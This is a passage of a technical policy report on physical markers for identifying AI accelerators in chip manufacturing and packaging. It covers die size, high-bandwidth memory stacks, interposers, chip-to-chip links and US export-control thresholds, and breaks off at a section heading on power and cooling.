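The foundry has the design file, but the Bureau of Industry and Security notes that a contract can prohibit the foundry from analysing it, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. An inspector would therefore need both a legal right to use the file and the skill to interpret it.

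### Accelerators made from smaller dies

AMD has good reasons, unrelated to concealment, to use small dies. Grunewald and Phenicie mention manufacturing yield (the share of dies that work) and being able to use the most expensive process only where it helps.

Die size has a large effect on yield. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is about e^(−*DS*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit area and *S* is the die area. At an illustrative rate of one defect per 10 cm², 44% of 814 mm² dies would be free of defects, compared with 90% of 110 mm² dies. Switching off faulty units, as NVIDIA does, makes many of the defective dies usable, but not all.

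Splitting a processor into several dies also spreads its visible features across several wafers. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes eight compute dies on top of two larger ones, with further dies beside them for input and output. XPU.pub reports that the compute dies use a 2 nm process and the larger dies a 3 nm one. The matrix engines are on the compute wafer and the main cache is on the wafer for the larger dies, so an inspector who saw only one of these wafers would see only part of the accelerator.

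Lowering the size threshold does not solve this, because a threshold low enough to flag a 110 mm² compute die would also flag many phone processors. The inspector might do better to look for the larger dies underneath, or to wait until the packaging plant assembles the dies.

### Wafers that nobody cuts up

The American company Cerebras makes a single processor of about 46,000 mm² from most of a wafer. The foundry prints it as a grid of ordinary exposure fields, each within the reticle limit, and then adds wiring across the lanes between them. Someone who counted the fields would mistake the processor for several dozen large dies.

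A wafer-scale processor has wires across the lanes between dies, which a saw would cut if the wafer were divided into separate chips. An inspector who knows to look for these wires can easily recognise the processor, but a rule that only compared die areas with a reference list might not cover it.

### The half-size field of newer machines

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, has a new generation called high-NA EUV. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of the range of angles over which the optics collect light, and EUV stands for extreme ultraviolet, the light the machines use. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* says these machines can print features as small as 8 nm in one exposure, compared with 13 nm for the current generation.

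To collect light over a wider range of angles, the new optics shrink the mask's pattern by a factor of eight in one direction and four in the other. The exposure field is therefore only 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm². An 800 mm² accelerator does not fit, so its designer must either join two exposures (stitching) or split the design into smaller dies.

Tom's Hardware reports that stitching reduces a machine's output from up to 175 wafers per hour to around 125. The two halves must also line up almost perfectly. One engineer quoted by Semiconductor Engineering estimates that a misalignment of 2 nm would change the size of critical features by at least 10%. Designers can limit the loss of performance by keeping important circuits away from the join, which reduced it to about 0.2% in one set of simulations.

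A stitched die would still measure 800 mm² and still look like an accelerator to anyone counting the dies on a wafer. Splitting the design into smaller dies would weaken the marker, because no die could then exceed 429 mm² and about 132 of that size would fit on a wafer. Dies of that size would still be much larger than most phone processors.

This pressure on designers may not last long. Nellis reports that TSMC plans to use high-NA machines in high-volume production from 2030, and that ASML expects double-size masks, which would restore the full field, to be ready for volume production by 2033. Both dates could slip. AMD adopted small dies without this pressure, so the larger masks might not bring large dies back.

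### Who could check

Several steps in chip manufacture depend on the size of the die. The mask maker has the pattern, the foundry programs the lithography machine with the field size, and both placing the test probes and sawing the wafer require the die spacing. If different companies do these steps, an inspector can compare their records, and a false declaration would have to be consistent across all of them. The simplest check is to take one wafer out of its container and measure its dies.

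Outside laboratories such as TechInsights can examine a chip after it has gone on sale. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) examined a package from a commercial server. Its *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* identified the process node, memory cell type and block layout, and calculated how much of the die was logic, memory and interface circuits. Its *TSMC 4NP Process Technology (NVIDIA variant) Process Analysis* (2025) used electron microscopes to study the B200's transistors and wiring. The public summaries of such work need to be read with some care, because the one for the B200 gives 208 billion transistors for a single die, which is NVIDIA's total for both dies.

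An inspectorate could buy chips on the open market, record their die sizes and layouts, and compare a die from the factory with those records. For a known product, this would be quick and wouldn't require the designer's files. A design that had never been on sale would have no match, and the inspectorate would need the foundry to hand over a die for analysis.

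## High-bandwidth memory and its attachment

NVIDIA's H100 has one huge die and AMD's MI355X has eight small compute dies, so their wafers look very different. But both chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is found in nearly all current data-centre accelerators and few other chips. HBM may therefore be the best single marker of an AI accelerator, especially at the packaging plant, where the memory and the processor are first joined.

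### How the memory works

Ordinary DRAM sits in its own packages on the circuit board. Relatively narrow channels connect it to the processor, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). An HBM stack consists of several DRAM dies on top of one another. Thin vertical wires called through-silicon vias run through the dies and connect them to a base die at the bottom, a logic chip that passes data between the memory and the processor. The stack sits right beside the processor on an interposer, whose wiring is fine enough to fit more than a thousand data wires for each stack.

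A memory's peak bandwidth depends on the number of data wires and the speed of each:

Bandwidth (GB/s) = interface width (bits) × speed per pin (Gb/s) ÷ 8

HBM3E has a 1,024-bit interface and typically runs at 9.2 to 9.8 Gb/s per pin, according to Siemens (2026), which sells chip-design software. At 9.6 Gb/s, a stack delivers 1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8, or about 1,229 GB/s (dividing by eight converts bits to bytes). The next generation, HBM4, has a 2,048-bit interface. JEDEC, the industry body that publishes memory standards, specifies speeds of up to 8 Gb/s per pin for HBM4, or up to 2,048 GB/s per stack. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron face HBM4 race*, reported in July that the market was likely to move from HBM3E to HBM4 in the second half of the year.

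The table compares HBM with GDDR and with LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, at typical speeds.

| Memory | Interface (bits) | Speed per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR5X in a phone | 64 | 8.5 | 68 |
| GDDR7, one chip | 32 | 28 | 112 |
| GDDR7, 16 chips on a top gaming card | 512 | 28 | 1,792 |
| HBM3E, one stack | 1,024 | 9.6 | 1,229 |
| HBM3E, eight stacks | 8,192 | 9.6 | 9,830 |
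| HBM4, one stack | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 |
| HBM4, eight stacks | 16,384 | 8 | 16,384 |

Each GDDR7 pin is about three times as fast as an HBM3E pin, but HBM has far more pins. Matching the bandwidth of eight HBM3E stacks would take 88 GDDR7 chips, and there is no room for that many close to one processor. An accelerator designer who gives up HBM therefore has to accept much less bandwidth or find another way to keep the arithmetic units busy.

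Accelerators often run their memory below its top speed. NVIDIA's B200 has eight HBM3E stacks and a listed bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s, which works out to 7.8 Gb/s per pin. Making a stack taller adds capacity but no bandwidth, because all the dies share one interface. According to Siemens, an HBM3E stack holds 24 GB with eight DRAM dies and 36 GB with twelve. HBM4 allows up to sixteen dies and 64 GB.

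### Stacks per accelerator

AI Frontiers reports that the first product to use HBM was a gaming GPU, AMD's Fiji, in 2015. NVIDIA's P100 brought HBM to data centres the following year.

| NVIDIA chip | Announced | Memory | Working stacks | Capacity at launch (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | HBM2 | 4 | 16 |
| V100 | 2017 | HBM2 | 4 | 16 |
| A100 | 2020 | HBM2 | 5 | 40 |
| H100 | 2022 | HBM3 | 5 | 80 |
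| H200 | 2023 | HBM3E | 6 | 141 |
| B300 | 2025 | HBM3E | 8 | 288 |
| Rubin | 2026 | HBM4 | 8 | 288 |

Capacity has grown 18-fold over this period, while the number of stacks has doubled. A marker defined as "at least four stacks" would have flagged every chip in the table, whereas a threshold in gigabytes would have needed regular revision. Other companies' chips have similar stack counts. AMD's MI355X and Huawei's Ascend 910C each have eight.

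The number of stacks has grown slowly, partly because each one needs space beside the processor. An HBM3E stack is about 11 mm wide, and the longest die a lithography machine can print in one exposure is 33 mm, so three stacks fit along each long side, giving the six positions on an H100. The B300 and Rubin have two large dies per package, so they have more edge for memory.

### Interface circuits on the logic die

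The first sign that a chip will use HBM appears on the logic wafer, which the foundry makes about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, according to Epoch AI. The die already has a memory controller, which schedules reads and writes, and a physical layer (PHY), which sends and receives the electrical signals. The PHY forms a strip along the edge of the die, under closely packed contacts for the data wires.

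These contacts are typically about 55 micrometres apart, less than half the spacing in ordinary chip packages. Fine contacts alone show only that the die needs an interposer or something similar. Several identical blocks of fine contacts along the die's edges, each the right size for a stack, are much stronger evidence of HBM. The design file is clearer still because it shows the width of the memory interface. The H100's is 6,144 bits wide, exactly enough for six stacks of 1,024 bits each.

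HBM interfaces help identify AMD's accelerators, whose compute dies are easy to confuse with phone processors. In the MI355X, as in the earlier MI300 series, these interfaces are on the larger dies beneath the compute dies. An inspector would therefore find them on the wafers for the larger dies but not on the compute wafers.

Many designers buy the interface ready-made, so a third company knows about it besides the designer and the foundry. Cadence and Synopsys both promote HBM4 interface designs in JEDEC's announcement of the standard, and Synopsys says several customers have already adopted its version. An inspectorate could use their sales records to learn who is planning a chip with HBM before any wafer is made.

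The interface shows how many stacks a die can use, but the maker may attach or switch on fewer. It may not reveal the generation of memory, because JEDEC says a single controller can support both HBM3 and HBM4. It also doesn't distinguish an H100 from an H20 if the two share a die design.

### Deliveries to the packaging plant

The packaging plant joins the processor and the memory. Epoch AI estimates that packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment and that the HBM must arrive before then. The memory maker records how many stacks it sent and to whom, and the packaging plant records how many it received. Often the chip designer buys the memory directly, and then it has a third set of records.

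An inspector can compare these deliveries with the number of packages the plant makes. The invented figures below cover three months at a plant that puts eight stacks in every package.

| | Stacks |
|---|---|
| In store at the start | 50,000 |
| Delivered | 800,000 |
| In store at the end | 90,000 |
| Used (50,000 + 800,000 − 90,000) | 760,000 |
| In 90,000 finished packages | 720,000 |
| In 3,000 scrapped packages | 24,000 |
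| Unexplained | 16,000 |

The 16,000 unexplained stacks would be enough for 2,000 undeclared accelerators. But they might instead have been lost, broken or miscounted, so the inspector would have to look for them. The plant would need to keep its scrapped packages, because it could otherwise hide production by claiming more failures than it had.

American law already requires a similar count in one narrow case. Under a licence exception for less advanced HBM, an exporter that sends stacks to certain packaging plants must check that the same number comes back inside finished chips. A discrepancy of more than 1% is a "red flag" that the exporter must resolve, or report to the government within 60 days. That threshold is reasonable for catching large diversions but too loose for a strict treaty. One per cent of 800,000 stacks is 8,000, enough for 1,000 accelerators. If each matched an H100,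 they would fill 62 clusters at the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

The calculation also depends on how many stacks go into each package. An inspector who assumed six per H100, when the plant was fitting five working stacks and a blank, would underestimate output by a sixth.

Counting gigabytes or DRAM dies instead of stacks would add another error, because stacks contain different numbers of dies. The market-research firm TrendForce says that several accelerator designers are considering stacks of eight DRAM dies for 2027 instead of the twelve they had planned, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%*. Memory is scarce, and shorter stacks would let them build more accelerators from the same supply. For example, if each accelerator uses eight stacks, 96 million DRAM dies are enough for 1 million accelerators with twelve-die stacks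 or 1.5 million with eight-die stacks.

Stockpiling makes it uncertain when delivered memory will be used. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the American controls of December 2024, and that Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the month before the controls took effect. At eight stacks per chip, these 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. The buyers could use them years later, when the delivery records for that period would show nothing unusual.

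Still, this episode suggests that comparing supply with known production can work. In its data on chip components, Epoch AI estimates how much HBM went to NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon each quarter and compares this with total supply. It could not attribute about 38% of the supply in the last quarter of 2024 to these four companies, which fits the reports of Chinese stockpiling. The quarterly estimates are uncertain, and the unattributed share includes modelling errors and other buyers. But Epoch AI had only public information, and an inspector with delivery records should be able to make better estimates.

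### Stacks in the package

Once the plant has mounted the stacks, anyone looking at the open package can count them as a row of rectangles on either side of the processor. If a lid or heat spreader later covers them, counting requires an X-ray or the plant's records. Neither a visual count nor an X-ray can reliably show which stacks work. The final tester can, because its program reads and writes the memory, but the maker may later disable some of it.

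Inspectors can also tell from the package whether a die with HBM interfaces has received memory, which they cannot tell from the logic wafer. By this stage, however, the chip is only about eight weeks from shipment, so an inspectorate that waited for the package would have less time to investigate.

### How much HBM goes into AI chips

Epoch AI provides the best figures on how specific HBM is to AI. It estimates that the AI chips of NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. On these figures, HBM was a much stronger sign of an AI chip than an advanced logic die was.

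Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) adds that the four companies took nearly all the supply in the second half of 2025. AI's total share is presumably higher, because the data do not include separate figures for several other AI chip designers, including Meta, Microsoft and Huawei.

These figures are estimates. Epoch AI infers the number of accelerators from company revenues, multiplies by the memory in each, and compares the result with a market size based on forecasts by the memory maker Micron. In about 5% of its simulations for 2025, the four companies used more HBM than the world produced, which cannot be right. The exact share is therefore doubtful, but only a very large error would bring HBM's share down close to the figure for logic dies.

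Price may be as important as engineering in limiting HBM mostly to AI accelerators. According to Epoch AI, HBM rose from about half of the component cost of these companies' AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. All three main suppliers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. At these prices, HBM is too expensive for most other products. If it became cheap and plentiful, manufacturers might use it in graphics cards and ordinary servers, both of which JEDEC lists among the intended uses of HBM4. Identifying accelerators by their HBM could then produce a higher rate of false alarms, even if accelerators themselves had not changed.

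### The export control on HBM

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) added HBM to the American control list as paragraph 3A090.c. Exporters need a licence to send covered HBM to China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, and the bureau applies a presumption of denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The rule also applies to HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea, because they use American manufacturing equipment.

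The control uses a measure called memory bandwidth density:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack or package (mm²)

The control covers HBM with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per mm². The bureau chose density over total bandwidth so that a designer could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. An HBM3E stack measuring 11 by 11 mm (121 mm²) with a bandwidth of 1,229 GB/s has a density of about 10.2 GB/s per mm², about five times the threshold. The areas in the table are approximate.

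| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 chip | 112 | 168 | 0.7 |
| HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2E stack | 461 | 110 | 4.2 |
| HBM3 stack | 819 | 121 | 6.8 |
| HBM3E stack | 1,229 | 121 | 10.2 |

The rule leaves a wide gap between HBM and other memory, and the bureau says that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. A maker would have to slow an HBM3E stack to less than 1.9 Gb/s per pin, about a fifth of its normal speed, to bring it below the threshold. Legal status therefore matches physical type far better for memory than for processors, where NVIDIA could bring the H20 just under a threshold by disabling part of a die. Memory with the same density is covered even if it does not follow JEDEC's standards.

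A second figure, 3.3 GB/s per mm², limits the licence exception that requires exporters to count stacks. Under this limit, HBM2 may qualify for the exception, but later generations do not. To use the exception, the exporter must sell directly to the designer of the finished chip and ship directly to the packaging plant. The licence requirement itself begins at 2 GB/s per mm², although *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 3.3 as the point where country-wide controls begin.

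3A090.c applies to HBM as a separate component. It no longer applies once a plant has packaged the HBM with a processor into a chip whose main function is processing. The chip's total processing performance and performance density then determine whether 3A090.a or 3A090.b covers it. The base die does not count as a processor for this purpose, so a complete HBM stack is still memory.

Under this exclusion, an H20's HBM would have been covered on the way to the packaging plant but not inside the finished chip, which was outside the performance thresholds. AI Frontiers reports that some companies exploited the exclusion to get HBM into China, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis believes this has since stopped. Deciding a chip's main function also requires judgement, while applying the density formula does not.

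### HBM as the best single marker

The argument for using HBM to identify accelerators is that leaving it out usually makes a chip slower, whereas a designer can change the shape and size of the dies fairly freely, as AMD has done. CSIS calls an accelerator joined to HBM "the basic blueprint for all advanced AI chips", while the bureau says that HBM is in almost all advanced chips for AI data centres.

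HBM is also easier to track than most features of a chip, because it arrives as a separate, countable component from a few suppliers. According to AI Frontiers, the three largest producers make 97% of HBM wafers. Scher and colleagues suggest starting by monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication and the steps that follow. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that with so few producers, governments could halt production altogether if monitoring failed.

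Some chips that are not for AI, such as certain scientific and network processors, also use HBM, and some AI chips do without it. The non-AI chips are a manageable problem as long as they are few, but AI chips without HBM are a more serious one. The high share of HBM that goes into AI does not show how many AI chips lack it, and an inspectorate that relied on HBM alone would give designers a reason to try alternatives.

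HBM is also a poor guide to arithmetic speed, since both the H20 and the much faster H100 have it. Its presence correctly identifies both chips as accelerators, but is little help in determining whether a chip exceeds an arithmetic threshold.

The number of suppliers may not stay small either. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker, already produces second-generation HBM and is developing a newer version, according to AI Frontiers, and Huawei has announced HBM of its own. AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese companies could make about 7 million units in 2026, enough for about 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each if 30% of the finished chips fail. It calls these units "dies", but the arithmetic works only if they are complete stacks. Seven million single DRAM dies would make fewer than 900,000 stacks of eight, enough for about 77,000 working accelerators. AI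 Frontiers calls its figures highly uncertain. At either scale, an inspectorate that monitored only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would miss the Chinese production.

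## Interposers and high-speed links

Manufacturers usually join HBM to a processor by mounting both on an interposer, a method called 2.5D packaging. In *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, TSMC engineers Hou, Lee and colleagues explain that the method is called 2.5D rather than 3D because the dies on top contain working circuits but the layer beneath only connects them.

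### Building the package

*CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (Hu, Liang and colleagues) describes TSMC's CoWoS process, which starts with the interposer. The foundry makes it from a plain silicon wafer, adding through-silicon vias, several layers of wiring and often capacitors that steady the power supply. The interposer usually exceeds the reticle limit, so TSMC joins the patterns from as many as four masks.

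The plant then places tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer, on microbumps, which are solder contacts 30 to 60 micrometres apart. Resin fills the gaps, and a saw cuts the wafer into modules, each with one interposer and its dies. Finally the plant solders each module to a substrate, a stiff organic board with coarser wiring, and adds a lid or a metal ring to keep it flat.

Manufacturers test dies before assembly and packages afterward. They try to put only working dies on the interposer, because a failed package can waste good memory and logic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-component data allows for these losses. New package designs also go through endurance tests. Hu and colleagues cycled theirs between −40 and 125 °C 1,500 times.

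The most useful time to inspect an interposer may be before assembly. The contacts on a bare interposer show where each die and memory stack will go, so an inspector who can read the pattern can count the memory sites before any HBM arrives.

### Interposers and bridges

TSMC's CoWoS-S uses a full silicon interposer. Large interposers are expensive because one defect can ruin the whole piece and only about 15 interposers of 2,500 mm² fit on a wafer. TSMC's *CoWoS* page gives a maximum size of about 2,700 mm² and recommends other versions for anything larger.

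CoWoS-L replaces the single sheet of silicon with small silicon bridges set in resin, with layers of coarser organic wiring above and below. The bridges carry the dense connections between neighbouring dies. Hou and colleagues used six bridges in a test package with two logic dies and four memory stacks, and 18 bridges in a package with six logic dies and twelve stacks. TSMC also offers CoWoS-R, whose interposer contains only polymer and copper, with lines 2 micrometres wide.

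Intel's EMIB uses bridges embedded in the organic substrate instead of an interposer, and the dies sit directly on the substrate. A newer variant, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges to deliver power.

| Structure | Example | Where the finest wiring is | What an observer can see before the dies go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full silicon interposer | CoWoS-S | Across the whole interposer | A silicon wafer with a repeated pattern of contacts |
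| Organic layer with silicon bridges | CoWoS-L | In bridges between neighbouring dies | Bridges on a carrier wafer, until resin and wiring cover them |
| Bridges in the substrate | EMIB | In bridges inside the substrate | A substrate with patches of closely spaced contacts |

A rule that defined an accelerator by its interposer would miss chips packaged with EMIB. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports a DIGITIMES forecast that Amazon will use EMIB for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027 and that Google will adopt EMIB-T for its TPU v9 in 2028. Both chips would still need dense wiring beside the processor, so a better rule would refer to that wiring rather than to any one way of providing it.

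### Size and memory sites

An interposer has to be at least as large as the silicon on top of it. The table lists a minimum interposer size for each of four NVIDIA accelerators, calculated by adding the approximate areas of its logic dies and memory stacks. The reticle limit used is 858 mm².

| Accelerator | Logic dies (mm²) | Memory sites | Minimum interposer (mm²) | In reticles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
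| V100 (2017) | 815 | 4 | 1,180 | 1.4 |
| A100 (2020) | 826 | 6 | 1,380 | 1.6 |
| H100 (2022) | 814 | 6 | 1,540 | 1.8 |
| B200 (2024) | About 1,600 | 8 | 2,570 | 3.0 |

Real interposers are larger because dies need gaps between them and a margin around the edge. Casas's *TSMC Unveils World's Largest CoWoS Interposer* describes one that TSMC developed with Broadcom, which had room for six stacks and measured about 1,700 mm², or two reticles. 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors with 40X the performance* places AMD's MI300X in the class with interposers of up to 3.3 reticles, and TSMC has made CoWoS-L interposers of 3.5 reticles since 2024.

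Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* reports that packages of 5.5 reticles, with up to 12 stacks, are now in mass production. TSMC plans packages of 9.5 reticles for 2027 and 14 reticles, with 20 stacks, for 2028. A 14-reticle interposer would be about 12,000 mm², slightly larger than a compact disc. Hou and colleagues explain that these plans are difficult because large packages warp, and beyond about five reticles it becomes hard to attach the module to its substrate.

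Size thresholds should be in square millimetres rather than reticles, because TSMC's engineers count a reticle as 830 mm² and others count it as 858 mm². "3.3 reticles" can therefore mean 2,740 or 2,830 mm², a difference of about the area of an HBM2 stack.

An interposer alone is much weaker evidence of an AI accelerator. TSMC's first CoWoS product, in 2012, was a programmable chip from Xilinx, and later customers included makers of supercomputer processors and network chips. Size rules out some of these other chips, but not all. *谁在抢CoWoS？*, a July 2026 article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports Morgan Stanley's forecasts for two server processors that use this packaging. NVIDIA's Vera would need more than 100,000 wafers for 5.75 million chips, or at most 57 per wafer. AMD's Venice would need 270,000 wafers for 6.75 million chips, or 25 per wafer.

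The formula for dies per wafer gives an area of about 900 mm² for interposers that fit 57 to a wafer and about 1,700 mm² for those that fit 25. Venice's interposer is therefore roughly as large as an H100's, and a size threshold low enough to catch the H100 would also flag Venice. But neither server processor uses HBM, so counting memory sites would exclude both. An interposer that spans two or more reticles and has six or more memory sites is much better evidence of an accelerator than either feature alone.

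### Who buys the capacity

Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity for their AI chips in 2025, about the same as their share of HBM, so a chip on a CoWoS line that year was very probably an AI accelerator.

Morgan Stanley's forecasts suggest that this is changing. The table gives them by customer, in thousands of wafers.

| Customer | 2026 | Share | 2027 | Share |
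|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 780 | 56% | 1,222 | 46% |
| Broadcom | 300 | 22% | 484 | 18% |
| AMD | 130 | 9% | 530 | 20% |
| Amazon's two product lines | 88 | 6% | 126 | 5% |
| MediaTek | 40 | 3% | 180 | 7% |
| Others | 46 | 3% | 140 | 5% |
| Total | 1,384 | | 2,682 | |

(华尔街见闻 rounds NVIDIA's 2027 figure to 1,200, but the total and the increase it reports both imply 1,222.) Broadcom and MediaTek buy capacity partly for Google's TPUs, so Google does not appear under its own name. Broadcom's wafers also include network switch chips, which an inspector who knew only the customer's name could not tell apart from the TPUs.

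AMD's share doubles partly because of server processors. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, attributes the shift to demand for processors that run AI agents. If the forecasts are right, Vera and Venice alone will take about 370,000 wafers, or one in seven. Both chips will often work next to accelerators in the same data centres, but they are not accelerators.

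The proportion will also differ between plants. DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million wafers in 2027. It expects the packaging companies ASE and Amkor to handle another 466,000 with similar methods, 5.5 times as many as they will in 2026. (The sum is within 2% of Morgan Stanley's total.) Server processors account for much of the growth at ASE and Amkor, so a 2.5D package there would be weaker evidence of an accelerator than one at TSMC. Inspectors still could not ignore the smaller plants, because DIGITIMES expects companies other than TSMC to package about 3.7 million (14.2%) of the 26 million high-end accelerators shipped in 2027.

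Public figures for TSMC's packaging capacity are outside estimates, because the company does not publish its own. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI uses a range of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month; *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) gives a target of 125,000; and TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reports 130,000. These estimates vary too much to reveal a diversion of a few thousand wafers. Plant operators should have much more accurate figures, and their plants have little idle capacity in which to hide production. In July, TSMC's chief executive described capacity as "extremely tight", as quoted in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026).

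TSMC currently flies wafers from its Arizona factory to Taiwan because it has no packaging capacity anywhere else, according to TecnoAndroid. TSMC reportedly plans to add packaging capacity in Arizona, which would give inspectors another site to cover.

### Links between chips

Training a large model takes many accelerators, which constantly exchange intermediate results over links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Each end of a link has transceivers, circuits that convert the chip's internal data into a very fast stream of bits and back. The transceivers form rows of identical blocks along the edge of the die. On the H100, the memory interfaces take up the long sides and most of the links are on a short side.

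A transceiver looks different from an HBM interface because it solves a different problem. HBM is millimetres away, so a designer can use thousands of fairly slow wires. Another accelerator may be a metre away, where thousands of wires would be impractical, so each one has to be much faster. The H100's NVLink has 18 links, each with two lanes in each direction, and a lane carries 100 gigabits per second on a pair of wires:

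18 links × 2 lanes × 100 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 450 GB/s in each direction

Manufacturers usually quote link bandwidth as the sum of both directions, which gives 900 GB/s for NVLink on the H100. The H100 die has only 36 NVLink lanes in each direction, compared with 6,144 data connections for memory. The circuit blocks for the NVLink lanes are larger than those for HBM and contain more analogue circuitry.

| Chip | Links | Speed per link, both directions (GB/s) | Total (GB/s) |
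|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 12 | 50 | 600 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 18 | 50 | 900 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 18 | 100 | 1,800 |
| AMD MI300X | 7 | 128 | 896 |
| Gaming GPU with one standard PCIe connection | 1 | 128 | 128 |

AMD reaches almost the same total bandwidth as the H100 with fewer, wider links. Google's TPU v4 has six links, one for each neighbour in a three-dimensional grid. The total bandwidth therefore matters more than the number of links, since an inspector who looked for 18 blocks of a certain shape would recognise only NVIDIA's chips. An inspector can estimate the total from the number of lanes and the generation of transceiver, but cannot tell from the blocks what they are used for. Some of AMD's blocks can carry either its own protocol or PCIe, the standard connection for computer components.

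High-speed links help distinguish accelerators from NVIDIA's GB202 gaming die, which is nearly as large and has a similar layout but lacks NVLink. An observer could see the difference along the die's edge. However, relying on links alone would mean missing NVIDIA's L40S server card, which has no NVLink, and mistaking network switch chips for accelerators, because they consist largely of transceivers.

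### The 600 GB/s rule

The first American definition of an advanced AI chip was based partly on the speed of these links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) created entry 3A090, which covered chips that met two conditions. They had to have an arithmetic performance of at least 4,800, on a measure close to today's TPP, and a total transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s. The transfer rate counted both directions and all inputs and outputs except those to volatile memory (working memory such as HBM).

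The thresholds closely matched the A100, which scored 4,992 on that scale and had 600 GB/s from NVLink alone. The link condition made sense because a fast chip that exchanges data slowly is less useful in a large cluster. It also exempted fast chips without such links.

A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so NVIDIA reduced the number of active NVLink connections in its versions for China and left the peak 16-bit speed of their matrix engines unchanged. The A800 had eight active connections instead of the A100's twelve, and the H800 had eight instead of the H100's eighteen, which gave each chip 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. The H800's PCIe connection brought its total to 528 GB/s, still below the limit.

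The bureau had partly anticipated this. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate, so a setting that a customer could reverse would not have exempted a chip. NVIDIA said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. A permanent change to a finished chip satisfied the rule, even though the die still had the transceivers for the missing links.

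Cutting a chip's link bandwidth by more than half reduces its training speed by a smaller proportion. Suppose, as an invented example, that an H100 cluster spends 10% of its time exchanging data over NVLink and the rest calculating. The H800's NVLink bandwidth is 400 GB/s instead of 900 GB/s, so the exchange takes 2.25 times as long and the whole job takes 0.90 + 0.10 × 2.25 = 1.125 times as long. The loss is smaller still if the software calculates while data is moving. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s with software designed to do this.

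In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link condition. As Export Compliance Daily reported, it wanted to cover chips below the 2022 limits that were still useful for training advanced AI. Mondaq describes how the new rule removed interconnect bandwidth and made performance density an alternative to raw performance. The A800 and H800 were then covered on performance alone. (One of the bureau's replies to public comments in the same document says that it "retains" the transfer rate in 3A090, but the revised thresholds contain no such figure.)

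Transfer rate remained a criterion in a less restrictive entry. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* lists the 2022 version, which covered a chip with either 8 trillion operations per second or a transfer rate of 150 GB/s. Either condition was sufficient, so reducing a fast chip's transfer rate would not have removed it from this entry.

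NVIDIA made the opposite trade-off in its next product for China, the H20. It has the full 900 GB/s of NVLink but much lower arithmetic throughput, because by then the law limited arithmetic and not links. If the H100, H800 and H20 share a die design, one kind of wafer has supplied three products whose legal status has differed at times. A foundry inspector in 2022 could not have determined whether the finished chip would be covered by counting the transceivers on that wafer.

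A rule could instead count the links built into the die, whether or not they work in the finished product, so disabling some would not change the count. To get below the limit, a company would have to leave transceivers out of the design, which means new masks and a visibly different wafer. The rule would disadvantage makers who disable links for ordinary reasons, such as a manufacturing defect, because it would treat their weaker products as if every link worked. The same choice between counting what is built and counting what works arises for arithmetic units and memory interfaces. Interposer area is harder to manipulate because nobody can switch it off, although a plant can leave a memory site empty or fill it with a blank.

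## Module shape, power draw and cooling after packaging

NVIDIA's H100 draws up to 700 watts at roughly 0.8 volts, a current of almost 900 amperes, and nearly all of that power becomes heat. A packaged accelerator therefore needs a lot of equipment to supply power and remove heat. This equipment is easy to recognise, and the accelerator would be difficult to run without some of it.

### From package to rack

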